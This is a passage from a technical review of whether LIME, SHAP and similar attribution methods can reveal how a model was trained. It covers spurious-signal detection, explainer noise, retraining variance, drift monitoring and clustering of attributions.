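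Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with simulated heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, almost as high as an ideal explainer's 1.000, while the discriminator's accuracy fell from 82% for the ideal heatmaps to 51% for noise. But Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two random images. The two teams therefore probably scaled their images differently, and the criticism may not apply to the original results.

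### What is the discriminator detecting?

Heatmaps for unrelated images revealed the contamination surprisingly well. The simulated ideal heatmaps, which highlight the stripe, or the place where it would be, only when a contaminated model would use it, were no more accurate than chance on such images. The real heatmaps must differ in some other way.

One possibility is that the contaminated models are more or less confident in general, because a spurious signal makes one class easier to learn. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, so a change in confidence can affect every heatmap.

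The discriminator may instead detect whether a model has seen the signal at all, since the clean models were trained without it. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the presence of watermarks in the training data explained 3% to 33% of the variation in the watermark's importance, while the watermark's correlation with the class explained at most 3%. Training a third group of models with the square on random images from every class would show whether the discriminator detects reliance on the signal or only exposure to it.

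### Who would have the labels?

The discriminator can succeed where people fail to reject contaminated models, because the explanations of clean and contaminated models can differ statistically without the difference being recognisable in a single model. Suppose contamination makes the edges of a heatmap 5% fainter. A person who inspects one model doesn't know how faint the edges should be, but a discriminator can learn this from 140 labelled models.

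Each shadow model is labeled as contaminated or not, so the investigator needs a signal to plant. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each discriminator on models with the same signal, although they describe the signal as unknown and don't give the discriminator a description of it. The investigator in the X-ray example doesn't know about the hospital's tag, so they couldn't train models contaminated with it.

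The investigator could plant many other signals and hope that the discriminator learns what different kinds of contamination have in common. A simple first check would be to train a discriminator on squares and test it on stripes. Someone who suspects the tag doesn't need the discriminator, because they can paste the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and compute the spurious score directly.

An investigator without labels could cluster the heatmaps and inspect the groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that early audits did this.

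### Suspecting an attribute without knowing the visual cue

Sometimes an investigator suspects that a model uses an attribute, such as a patient's sex, but doesn't know how the attribute shows up in the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this case in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*.

1. Train a reference model for the same task on data balanced by sex, and another model that predicts sex.
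2. Divide the test images into regions. For each model, rank the regions of every image by average attribution and take each region's median rank over all images.
3. Use regression to remove from the audited model's ranks, and from the sex model's ranks, whatever the reference model's ranks can predict.
4. Correlate what remains. A high correlation means that the audited model relies on the same regions as the sex model to an extent that the task itself doesn't explain.

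In one experiment, the models predicted from photographs of faces whether a person was blond. The most skewed training set had 10,000 images, only 50 of which were exceptions to the link between hair colour and gender. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for these faces. It was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays with a similar link between a lung condition and sex. As Achara and colleagues raised the number of exceptions to 4,000, the correlation became negative for faces and moved towards zero for X-rays. In the face experiments, the correlation changed little when they retrained all three models with new seeds.

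This is good evidence that attributions can reflect how skewed the training data were, even when people can't see the relevant cue. But the investigator has to name the attribute and have labels for it. With those labels, they could also compare the model's accuracy across groups. One of the face classifiers was right for only 21% of its worst group. That reveals the problem without attributions, but it doesn't show which parts of the image cause it.

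## How much do attributions change when the explainer is run again?

Rerunning LIME on the same model and input usually changes the attributions because LIME uses random draws, as do some versions of SHAP. Taking more draws reduces this noise. But attributions also depend on settings such as LIME's kernel width, and taking more draws doesn't remove the differences these settings cause.

### Noise from random draws

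*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) gives a simple way to measure LIME's noise. The tester keeps the image, the classifier, the division into patches and all the settings fixed, runs LIME $R$ times with new random copies, and averages Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_s$ over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho_s\bigl(\xi^{(a)}, \xi^{(b)}\bigr),$$

where $\xi^{(a)}$ is the attribution vector from run $a$. In a similar test, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images. Agreement on the order of the ten most important patches averaged 0.889, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

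Rankings can stay the same while the scores change, so an investigator who plans to compare scores should also measure how much they vary. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses one index for whether repeated runs select the same features and another for whether they give a feature the same coefficient. A handful of runs may be enough to estimate stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that stability estimates for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although on one dataset, using five runs made the features' scores look further apart than they were.

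The standard deviation of a score falls with the square root of the number of random copies $n$, at least once $n$ is fairly large:

$$\text{SD}(n) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

If the standard deviation of a feature's estimated score is 0.10 with 1,000 copies, it is 0.05 with 4,000 and 0.01 with 100,000. Suppose two models' true scores for a feature differ by 0.10. With 1,000 separate copies for each model, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.10 = 0.14$, so noise could easily hide or reverse the gap. With 100,000 copies each, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the gap is obvious.

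A remedy that takes less computation is to query both models on the same random copies. If LIME fits a linear model to all the features, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, and the weights depend only on the copies. The difference between the two models' attributions is exactly what LIME would return for the difference between their outputs. If the models nearly agree everywhere, almost all the noise cancels. The investigator should still repeat the comparison with a few other sets of copies, since the remaining difference depends on which copies LIME drew.

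Kernel SHAP has the same kind of noise because it usually samples the groups of known features (coalitions). According to *RelShap* (2026), Kernel SHAP picks a group size and then a random group of that size, but goes through every group of a given size when there are few features and the budget allows. Excluding the empty and full groups, there are a manageable 4,094 groups with 12 features, but over a million with 20. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, confirms that the sampled scores converge to the exact ones as more groups are sampled.

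Some versions of SHAP use no random sampling once the model, input and background data are fixed. For a linear model with independent features, the scores are given by the formula $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. Tree SHAP computes them exactly from a tree's branches, and Kernel SHAP is also deterministic if it evaluates every group of features. An investigator who can use one of these methods doesn't need to repeat the run, but still has to choose the background data.

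Choosing background rows at random also adds noise. In the lending model, income has a weight of 0.4. If income has a standard deviation of 20 in the population, its SHAP score has a standard deviation of $0.4 \times 20/\sqrt{m}$ across random backgrounds of $m$ rows. That is 0.8 for 100 rows and 0.25 for 1,000, compared with a score of 6 for the applicant in the example. Evaluating more groups of features doesn't reduce this noise. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SHAP became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

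### Settings that change what the explainer estimates

If one investigator draws background rows from a boom year and another from a recession, their SHAP scores will converge to different values, however many rows they use. Changing LIME's kernel width $\sigma$, which sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance, has a similar effect.

The patient with a fever and a cough shows how much these settings can matter. One model outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a second model adds 40 for each symptom, so it also outputs 80 for this patient. If LIME switches each symptom off half the time, its score for the fever under the first model settles on

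$$\frac{80}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}},$$

ignoring any penalty on large coefficients. Under the second model, the score is 40 for any width. The cough always gets the same score as the fever:

| Explainer and setting | Model that requires both symptoms | Model that adds 40 per symptom |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | 78.6 | 40 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 58.5 | 40 |
| LIME, σ = 2 | 45.0 | 40 |
| LIME, extremely wide kernel | 40 | 40 |
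| SHAP, all four combinations of symptoms equally common in the background | 30 | 20 |
| SHAP, background patients with no symptoms | 40 | 40 |

None of these numbers contains random error. An investigator who used σ = 1 for one audit and σ = 2 for the next would see the first model's score fall from 58.5 to 45.0 even though the model had not changed. Using the same settings for both models avoids this mistake, but an extremely wide kernel, or a background of healthy patients, gives the two models identical attributions for this patient although they work differently. It therefore makes sense to repeat a test with a few widths and backgrounds, keeping each one fixed across all the models.

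*Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the kernel width is especially hard to choose when there are many features. With a narrow kernel, the scores describe the model closer to the input, but most copies get very little weight. With 20 features and σ = 1, a typical copy has ten features switched off and gets a weight of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 copies are worth only about 21 equally weighted ones. The width therefore affects both the values the scores converge to and how many copies LIME needs to reach them.

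LIME's default grouping of numeric columns into quartiles is another such setting. With the grouping on, the coefficient for age is the effect of being in the same age group as the person. With it off, the coefficient is a slope, the change in output for each standard deviation increase in age. An investigator can't compare the two kinds of coefficient.

### Comparing a real change with the noise

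Patel measured both noise and the effect of a deliberate change. He trained a random forest to predict from census records whether a person earned over $50,000, then kept it fixed. He replaced each age with the midpoint of its age group before passing the records to the forest. He used three, five or ten groups, which either covered equal ranges of ages or held roughly equal numbers of people. Each time, he explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people, using Kernel SHAP with 1,500 sampled groups of features and LIME with 5,000 altered copies of each record and its own grouping turned off.

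Patel reran each explainer on the original ages with a new random seed to find the noise floor. The score for age, as a share of all the attributions for a person, typically moved by 0.0009 with SHAP and 0.0044 with LIME. LIME was about five times noisier, although the two methods didn't get equal amounts of computation.

The table compares the median change from grouping ages with the median change between reruns. The last column counts people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose change in SHAP score for age was larger than 95% of the changes between reruns.

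| Age groups | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal size | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal size | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal size | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

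SHAP registered every change clearly, even when almost all the predicted classes stayed the same. The forest's AUC on the full test set also barely moved, from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. An auditor who checked only classes and accuracy would have missed changes that were plain in the SHAP scores. (The predicted probabilities did change a little, so a comparison of those might have revealed them too.)

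These large changes don't mean that SHAP was unreliable. Patel proves that grouping the ages affects Kernel SHAP exactly as if the original forest were given rounded ages for both the person and the background data. With three groups of equal width, everyone under about 41 becomes 29, so a 40-year-old's score for age should change if the forest treats 40 and 29 differently. SHAP scores must also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, so any change in that difference must change the scores. In LIME, the linear model's intercept can absorb it.

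With LIME, rerunning the explainer changed the ranking of features more than grouping the ages did. The median rank correlation was 0.944 between two runs on the original ages, but at least 0.986 between original and grouped ages. However, Patel used the same random draws before and after grouping, so much of the noise cancelled in that comparison. The two reruns used different draws. The result therefore doesn't show that grouping makes LIME more stable, but an investigator who compares two separate LIME runs could easily mistake noise for a difference in the data, or miss a real difference as small as the effect of grouping.

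The choice of statistic also matters. The three most important features typically stayed the same under every grouping, with both explainers. Comparing only the top three would have shown no change, even where the SHAP score for age had moved by 59 times the noise.

In a smaller experiment, Patel also trained a second forest on grouped ages, the kind of difference that a check of preparation steps is meant to detect. The score for age, as a share of all the attributions, differed from the first forest's by a median of 0.020 with SHAP and 0.007 with LIME. Both figures exceed the noise from rerunning the explainer and are about twice the change with the fixed forest and five age groups. But Patel did not train a second forest on the original ages, so retraining alone may account for part of the increase. All of Patel's results come from one dataset, one feature and one type of model, so the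 ratios may be quite different elsewhere.

### Detectors that monitor a fixed model

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) trains a classifier on attributions to detect whether a model's incoming data have changed. The model stays fixed, and the classifier is trained to distinguish the model's attributions for new data from its attributions for data like the training set. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the new data differ in a way that affects the model. In one experiment, a model trained on Californian census records from 2014 was applied to 2018 records from across the United States. When the model predicted income, the attributions for Puerto Rico differed most, largely because of place of birth.

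Mougan Navarro's monitoring experiment resembles a test of training history, but it changes the inputs and holds the model fixed. An investigator of training history should compare different models on the same inputs. A high AUC in the monitoring experiment is therefore not evidence of how the model was made.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same event. Suppose a recession makes missed payments a worse sign but doesn't change who applies for loans. The existing lending model still has a weight of −6 for missed payments, so its attributions stay the same and the monitor detects no change. Mougan Navarro acknowledges that his method can't detect such a change without new labels. A model trained on the recession records would get a different weight, perhaps −9, and an investigator comparing the two models might well notice the difference.

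The monitoring research also shows that comparing two models' attributions can mislead if the models were explained on different people. Mougan Navarro used the attributions of a single income model to train a classifier to tell which of two racial groups a person belonged to. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.80, depending on the pair of groups, but 0.50 when groups were assigned at random. An investigator who explained one model on the first group and an identical copy on the second could get an AUC of 0.80 and wrongly conclude that the models had been trained differently.

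*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) compares LIME and SHAP as inputs to a classifier that tries to recognise a person's group. In its artificial data, group is correlated with one feature, which the model either uses or ignores. The classifier should recognise the group only when the model uses that feature, and it did about equally well with both explainers. SHAP gave more stable results, but the paper doesn't quantify the difference.

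Two later theses repeat this comparison. Ferrara (2026) reprints the paper, which he wrote with Mougan Navarro and others, in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. In the other thesis, Mougan Navarro also finds that the two explainers detect changes in data about equally well, and argues that LIME's random copies could cause false alarms and missed changes. The three works overlap too much to count as independent evidence that SHAP is more stable.

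LIME's noise did little harm here, probably because the classifier learns from thousands of people, whose attributions differ far more from person to person than from run to run. Noise matters more when an investigator compares only a few explanations, or looks for a change as small as those in most of Patel's LIME comparisons. LIME also took much longer than Tree SHAP in Mougan Navarro's timing tests, so averaging away its noise takes more time.

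### More stable versions of LIME

Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME that give more consistent results. These variants address different problems, and some are better suited to explaining a single model than to comparing models.

*S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test to decide whether LIME has drawn enough random copies of the input to select features reliably, and draws more if it hasn't. When the kernel is narrow, LIME wastes most of its copies by drawing them from everywhere and giving most of them a tiny weight. *GLIME* (2023) draws copies near the original more often instead. One version converges to the same scores as LIME, but faster, especially when the kernel is narrow. Both methods suit an investigator well because they reduce noise without changing what LIME estimates.

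OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while the linear model still fits well. If an investigator ran this search separately for each model, the widths could differ, and the models' attributions would then no longer be comparable. Choosing one width on a few shadow models and using it for all the others would be safer.

DLIME removes the randomness by replacing random copies with existing training records, grouped by hierarchical clustering, but an investigator often doesn't have those records. If two developers each ran DLIME on their own records, the attributions could differ even if the models were identical. Using the same public records for both models would avoid this problem.

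*BayLIME* (2020) combines the evidence from the copies with prior knowledge about the features, which makes the scores more consistent and less sensitive to the kernel. But using the same prior for two models also pulls their scores towards each other. If the prior and the copies have equal weight, each final score is the average of the prior value and the estimate from the copies. This halves both the noise and any difference between the models, so the difference is no easier to detect.

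*ITL-LIME* (2025) replaces random copies with real records, including some from a related dataset, and reports that repeated runs always selected the same features. In one of its tests, the overlap between runs was 79% for standard LIME and 97% for S-LIME. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they measure only consistency. An explainer that always returned the same vector would be perfectly stable, as Patel points out, but useless for telling models apart.

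### Different explainers disagree about the same model

LIME and SHAP estimate different quantities, so they can give different attributions even without noise, as they did for the patient with a fever and a cough.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explainers to the same predictions on tabular data, text and images to test how often the explainers disagreed. Where an explainer needed random samples, they increased the number until the explanations settled, or used far more than earlier work had recommended. The explainers still often disagreed. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

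Some pairs of explainers disagreed much more than others. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images divided into patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. On news articles, Kernel SHAP's correlations with the other methods were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that scores from different explainers weren't directly comparable.

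If one developer publishes SHAP scores and another publishes LIME scores for a similar model, a large gap between the scores isn't evidence that the developers used different training data, because the two explainers could produce the same gap on a single model. The investigator would have to run one explainer on both models, or run both explainers on every model, including the shadow models, and give a discriminator all the scores. But the gap between explainers may partly reflect the type of model. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, explainers' scores differed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regressions trained on the same data.

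## How much do attributions change when a model is retrained on the same data?

Training a model twice on the same records may well produce two models with nearly the same accuracy but quite different attributions. This happens because the data often don't determine which features a model should rely on, so the result depends on random choices made during training.

### Why the same data can lead to different models

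Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once as the applicant states it ($x_1$) and once as the employer confirms it ($x_2$), and the two figures agree in every training record. A linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ makes the same predictions on these records with weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or any other pair that adds up to 1. But for an applicant whose income is 15 above average, marginal SHAP gives 15 points to stated income and none to confirmed income when the weights are (1, 0), and the reverse when they are (0, 1).

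If the developer uses gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, the starting weights determine which of these models training produces. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how strongly the error responds to it. Because the two columns are identical, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays constant. If the best sum is 1, starting weights of (0.5, −0.5) end at (1, 0), and starting weights of (−0.5, 0.5) end at (0, 1). Neither longer training nor more records in which the two figures agree would change this.

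The explainer gives the two models different attributions because it queries them on inputs that never occur in the data. If it combines a stated income of 60 with a confirmed income of 45, the first model outputs 60 and the second outputs 45.

A penalty on the squares of the weights would remove the ambiguity, since (0.5, 0.5) has a smaller sum of squares than any other pair that adds up to 1. The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, wouldn't remove it, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same penalty.

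Strong correlations between features have a similar effect to exact copies, which are rare in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) analyses this for gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry similar information and the first tree uses one of them, that feature accounts for most of what they share and leaves less for the other to explain. In the paper's simplified model of two equally useful features with correlation $\rho$, the first feature ends up with $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the second, which is 1.3 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 times at 0.9. Random choices during training can decide which feature comes first, so retraining can reverse the ranking. Random forests, which build their trees independently, spread the credit more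 evenly as the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that no ranking can cover all the features, match every model and stay the same after retraining, because a fixed ranking can't match two models that rank the same features in opposite orders. A reversed ranking of two highly correlated features is therefore weak evidence of different training data. Adding up the attributions of such features may give a more stable number. In the income example, the sum is 15 for all the equivalent models.

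Neural networks can have many solutions that perform almost equally well, even without correlated features. The solution a developer gets may depend on the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) describes networks trained on a full biological dataset at every step, so the order of the examples could not affect the results. The features' ranks still varied between runs because of the random starting weights and dropout.

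### How easily can a discriminator separate retrained networks?

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson and colleagues used chest X-rays as well as the handwritten digits. Their X-ray data consisted of 77,483 images from a public collection, 47.2% of which showed edema, a build-up of fluid. They repeatedly fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network that someone had already trained on other images, to detect it. The architecture and the division into training and test images stayed the same throughout. In their experiments as a whole, they varied the random seed, the order of the training images and the dropout rate, and measured how much the explanations changed:

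1. Compute SHAP values for the same images under two versions of the model, $a$ and $b$.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell which version an explanation came from, and call its accuracy $M_{(a,b)}$.
3. Convert the accuracy to a separability of $2\,|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5|$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
4. Average the separability over all $\alpha$ pairs of versions and subtract it from 1.

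The result is the consistency of the explanations:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\bigr|}{\alpha} .$$

The last column of the table converts the consistency back to the average accuracy of the discriminator.

| Model | Images | Consistency | Discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 33% | 83% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 22% | 89% |
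| Convolutional network | Digits | 7% | 97% |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 0% | 100% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Digits | 94% | 53% |

Watson and colleagues summarise this as a consistency of about 33% for deep networks and 94% for kernel methods such as the SVM, but the two figures come from different datasets. On the digits, the deep networks scored between 0% and 22%, so the gap is even larger when both methods are compared on the same data. The X-ray networks scored higher, possibly because they all started from the same pre-trained weights.

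An SVM has essentially one solution for a given dataset and settings, so its score is unsurprising and doesn't show that it relies on more sensible features than the networks do. The networks' scores may be somewhat too low, because Watson and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy on its own training data, and overfitting can inflate that accuracy.

On the X-rays, the SHAP values of two versions differed in the background as well as in the lungs and heart, so the networks may have picked up different spurious signals. Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of different versions of the networks trained on the digits. The final layers were very similar, but a middle layer was quite different, which fits with networks reaching nearly the same predictions in different ways.

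The dropout rate is part of the training history because the developer chooses it, whereas the seed is incidental. Yet for the convolutional network, consistency was 9% when only the dropout rate differed, 6% when only the seed differed and 5% when only the order of the images differed. An investigator who could tell two such networks apart with 95% accuracy would have no reason to conclude that the developers used different dropout rates.

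### Six tasks with medical and biological records

Retrained models might agree more on tabular data, which usually have far fewer features than images. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, tested this on six tasks. For each task, they trained ten networks with different seeds and ten with different orders of the training records, all on the same training set. They also tested a remedy they call an explanation ensemble.

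| Task | Consistency, ordinary networks | Consistency, explanation ensembles | Performance, ordinary networks | Performance, explanation ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumours | 12% | 45% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| High long-term blood sugar | 59% | 94% | 83.1% | 72.3% |
| Level of long-term blood sugar | 53% | 60% | R² 0.59 | R² 0.55 |
| Type of DNA | 34% | 56% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Biological kingdom | 22% | 29% | 85.3% | 89.1% |
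| Death in hospital | 2% | 10% | AUC 0.78 | AUC 0.77 |

Consistency varied so much that an investigator can't take a figure from one task and assume that it holds for another. A large dataset didn't guarantee consistent explanations either. The lowest score was for predicting deaths, although the data covered 383,220 patients. (That task also used the most complex network, which may be the reason.)

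An explanation ensemble consists of several networks, ten in most of these experiments, that differ only in their seed or data order. The developer trains them together and averages their predictions. During training, a discriminator receives the SHAP values of one network and tries to identify which network they came from. The networks then learn to minimise

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(m_i(x), y\bigr) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(D(E_i(x)), i\bigr)\Bigr],$$

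where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The first term is the error of network $m_i$ on the task, and the second is the error of the discriminator $D$ on that network's explanations $E_i(x)$. Because of the minus sign, a network lowers its loss by making its explanations harder to recognise. The number $\beta$ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy.

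The remedy raised consistency on all six tasks but reduced performance. Watson and colleagues call the loss slight, which seems fair for most of the tasks but not for recognising high blood sugar, where accuracy fell by almost 11 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a discriminator could still separate two ensembles trained to predict deaths.

An investigator can't apply this remedy to a model that someone else has already trained. A dishonest developer might also use it to deceive the investigator, by training a model until a discriminator classifies its attributions as those of a model with a different training history.

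### Neural networks that predict credit default

The same problem matters to financial regulators, who may rely on explanations to check how a bank's model works. In the Bank of England working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to predict which of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan would default. They also trained two kinds of network for time series, LSTMs and GRUs, to predict the daily returns of British stocks. The networks for each task had the same training data but differed in seed, number of passes through the data, learning rate, layer size or optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights).

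Kumar and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between the SHAP values of every pair of networks, then rescaled it so that the most similar pair scored 100 and the least similar scored 0. They used a regression to estimate by how many points each kind of difference between two networks lowered their score. The figures for the stock models cover the period before the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

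| What differs between the two networks | Credit default | Stocks, LSTM | Stocks, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | −3.9 | −6.4 | −8.0 |
| Learning rate | −3.7 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Layer size | −3.7 | −3.8 | −3.7 |
| Optimiser | −1.2 twice | −7.3 twice | −3.2 twice |

For the credit default models, changing the seed affected the explanations about as much as changing the learning rate or layer size did. For the stock models, it affected them about twice as much. An investigator would therefore find it very hard to infer the learning rate or layer size from the distance between two networks' explanations. The stock models' predictions would have been a better guide to the learning rate, because changing it made the predictions 17 to 21 points less similar, compared with 1 to 4 points for changing the seed.

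The optimiser has two entries because the regression has separate terms for Adam and SGD. Their coefficients are identical in every column, which suggests that the terms duplicate each other and the regression split one effect equally between them, as in the income example. If so, changing the optimiser caused a drop of 2.4 points for credit default, 14.6 for LSTMs and 6.4 for GRUs. For LSTMs, that is more than twice the effect of the seed, so some training settings might be much easier to infer from attributions than others.

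Kumar and colleagues conclude that the networks' predictions agree much more than their explanations do. For credit default, the regression's baseline similarity was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations. But they rescaled each measure according to its own most and least similar pairs, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The customer's latest repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of the credit networks with a test accuracy above 78%, and the least important in another 34%. This probably exaggerates how much attributions differ between well-trained networks. About 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a network that ignored every feature and predicted that nobody would default could nearly reach the 78% threshold. Some of the networks may have learnt very little, in which case their attributions would mostly reflect their random starting weights.

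It is also odd for one feature to rank first and last equally often. This could happen if Kumar and colleagues averaged positive and negative SHAP values over customers before ranking the features. Positive and negative values largely cancel in such an average, so small differences between networks can change its sign. The comparison with logistic regression has a similar weakness, because it compares the networks' SHAP values with the regression's coefficients. The coefficients stayed stable, as we would expect, because logistic regression normally has a single solution.

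### Comparing differences between histories with differences within one

Since a discriminator can separate two networks that differ only in their seed, an investigator has to check whether models with different training histories differ more than models with the same history. The accuracy of a discriminator trained on a single pair is a poor measure of this, because it can reach 100% even when only the seed or the data order differs. It did so for the ResNets trained on the digits, so different training data couldn't have raised it.

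Squared distances between attribution vectors don't have this limit. Let $d$ be the distance between the average vectors of two histories, and let $V$ be the retraining variance, added up over all features and equal for both histories. If explainer noise is negligible, the squared distance between two models with the same history is $2V$ on average, and between two models with different histories it is $2V + d^2$. The ratio is

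$$R = 1 + \frac{d^2}{2V} .$$

In the earlier example about removing outliers, $d^2$ was 0.08. If each of the two scores varies across retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $V = 0.02$ and the ratio is 3. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio is only 1.22.

The histories can be distinguishable even when the ratio is near 1. Suppose we add 98 features whose attributions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 but don't depend on the outliers. $V$ rises from 0.02 to 1 and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.04. An investigator who knows the average vector for each history can still classify 92% of models correctly, because the classification rule ignores the extra features. An investigator with only a few shadow models would find it much harder to tell which features to ignore.

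The ratio can also exceed 1 by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) discusses this problem for sparse autoencoders, networks that break down another model's internal activity into simpler parts. It splits the variation in benchmark scores into differences between four variants of the training method, between three seeds per variant, and between snapshots from the same training run. Even if the scores are pure noise, the share due to the variants is above zero. Without snapshots, if there are three models per history and no real difference between histories, the averages of the histories still have a variance of $V/3$. Dividing this by the total of $V/3 + V$ would attribute 25% of the variation to a difference that doesn't exist. Subtracting $V/3$ from the variance of the averages corrects for this.

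How the investigator measures $V$ depends on the claim. *RoSHAP* (2026) estimates the distribution of a feature's importance by refitting the model on bootstrap samples, which are records drawn at random, with replacement, from the original data. The spread includes the effect of drawing different records, so it suits a claim about a kind of data. For a claim about one file, the investigator should keep the data fixed between runs, as in Bensmail's repeated training.

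Few studies report both kinds of difference for the same task, though Caraker and colleagues come close. With the training data fixed, the ranking of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 seeds, and this rose to 37% when the train-test split also changed. Most of the instability therefore occurred without any change in the data. The increase may not come entirely from the change in training data, since a new split also changes the records on which the models are explained.

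The test for shortcuts by Achara and colleagues gives a more encouraging result. In their face experiments, the correlation depended strongly on how skewed the training data were but changed little with new seeds, for either of the two architectures they tried. The difference between training histories was clearly much larger than the difference between seeds with the same history, though they don't report a ratio.

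Their measure is probably stable because it ranks whole regions of the image and takes medians over many images, which removes much of the detail that varies from seed to seed. A discriminator trained on two individual networks instead uses any detail that happens to distinguish them. An investigator could therefore use shadow models to look for a summary of the attributions that varies little between seeds but clearly between training histories. They should choose this summary before computing the target model's attributions, and check it on shadow models not used to find it.

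## Does clustering attributions recover training history without labels?

Suppose a regulator has 60 credit models from different lenders and suspects that some of the lenders used the same flawed dataset. Without shadow models trained on that dataset, the regulator can't train a discriminator, but they can compute an attribution vector for each model and check whether the vectors form groups. These groups reflect the largest source of variation in the attributions, so they will match the datasets only if few other differences between the models affect the attributions as much.

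### Grouping models, explanations or inputs

Research on clustering attributions covers three different tasks:

| Each point is | The groups may reflect |
|---|---|
| One model, explained on fixed reference inputs | Training history, architecture or chance in training |
| One explanation from a pool produced by several models | The source model or the input |
| One explanation, with all explanations from the same model | The input |

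Explanations from a single model all share one training history, so clusters among them can't correspond to different histories. Testing directly for such differences requires clustering either models or explanations pooled from several models.

Pooled explanations are hard to group by model because inputs often differ more than models do. In the lending example, one model has a weight of −6 for missed payments and another, trained on recession records, has −9. The background mean is one missed payment. For applicants with 0, 1, 2 and 3 missed payments, the first model's attributions are 6, 0, −6 and −12, and the second's are 9, 0, −9 and −18. The tightest split of these eight numbers into two groups puts applicants with two or three missed payments in one group and the rest in the other. Each group contains two explanations from each model, so the split doesn't help identify which model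 produced an explanation.

If the regulator knows which model produced each explanation, joining each model's explanations into one vector works better. The two models then become the points (6, 0, −6, −12) and (9, 0, −9, −18), and differences between applicants no longer interfere with comparing the models.

### How clustering works

K-means divides vectors into $k$ groups, where the investigator chooses $k$. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This lowers the total squared error,

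$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{a \in C_j} \lVert a - m_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $m_j$ is the average of group $C_j$. The result can depend on the starting centres, so it is usual to run k-means several times and keep the grouping with the lowest error.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. This produces a tree that the investigator can cut at any level. If the method measures the distance between two groups by their closest members, it can find long, curved groups, but a few stray vectors between two groups may cause it to merge them. Spectral clustering links nearby vectors in a network and divides the network where the links are weakest, so it can also find curved groups.

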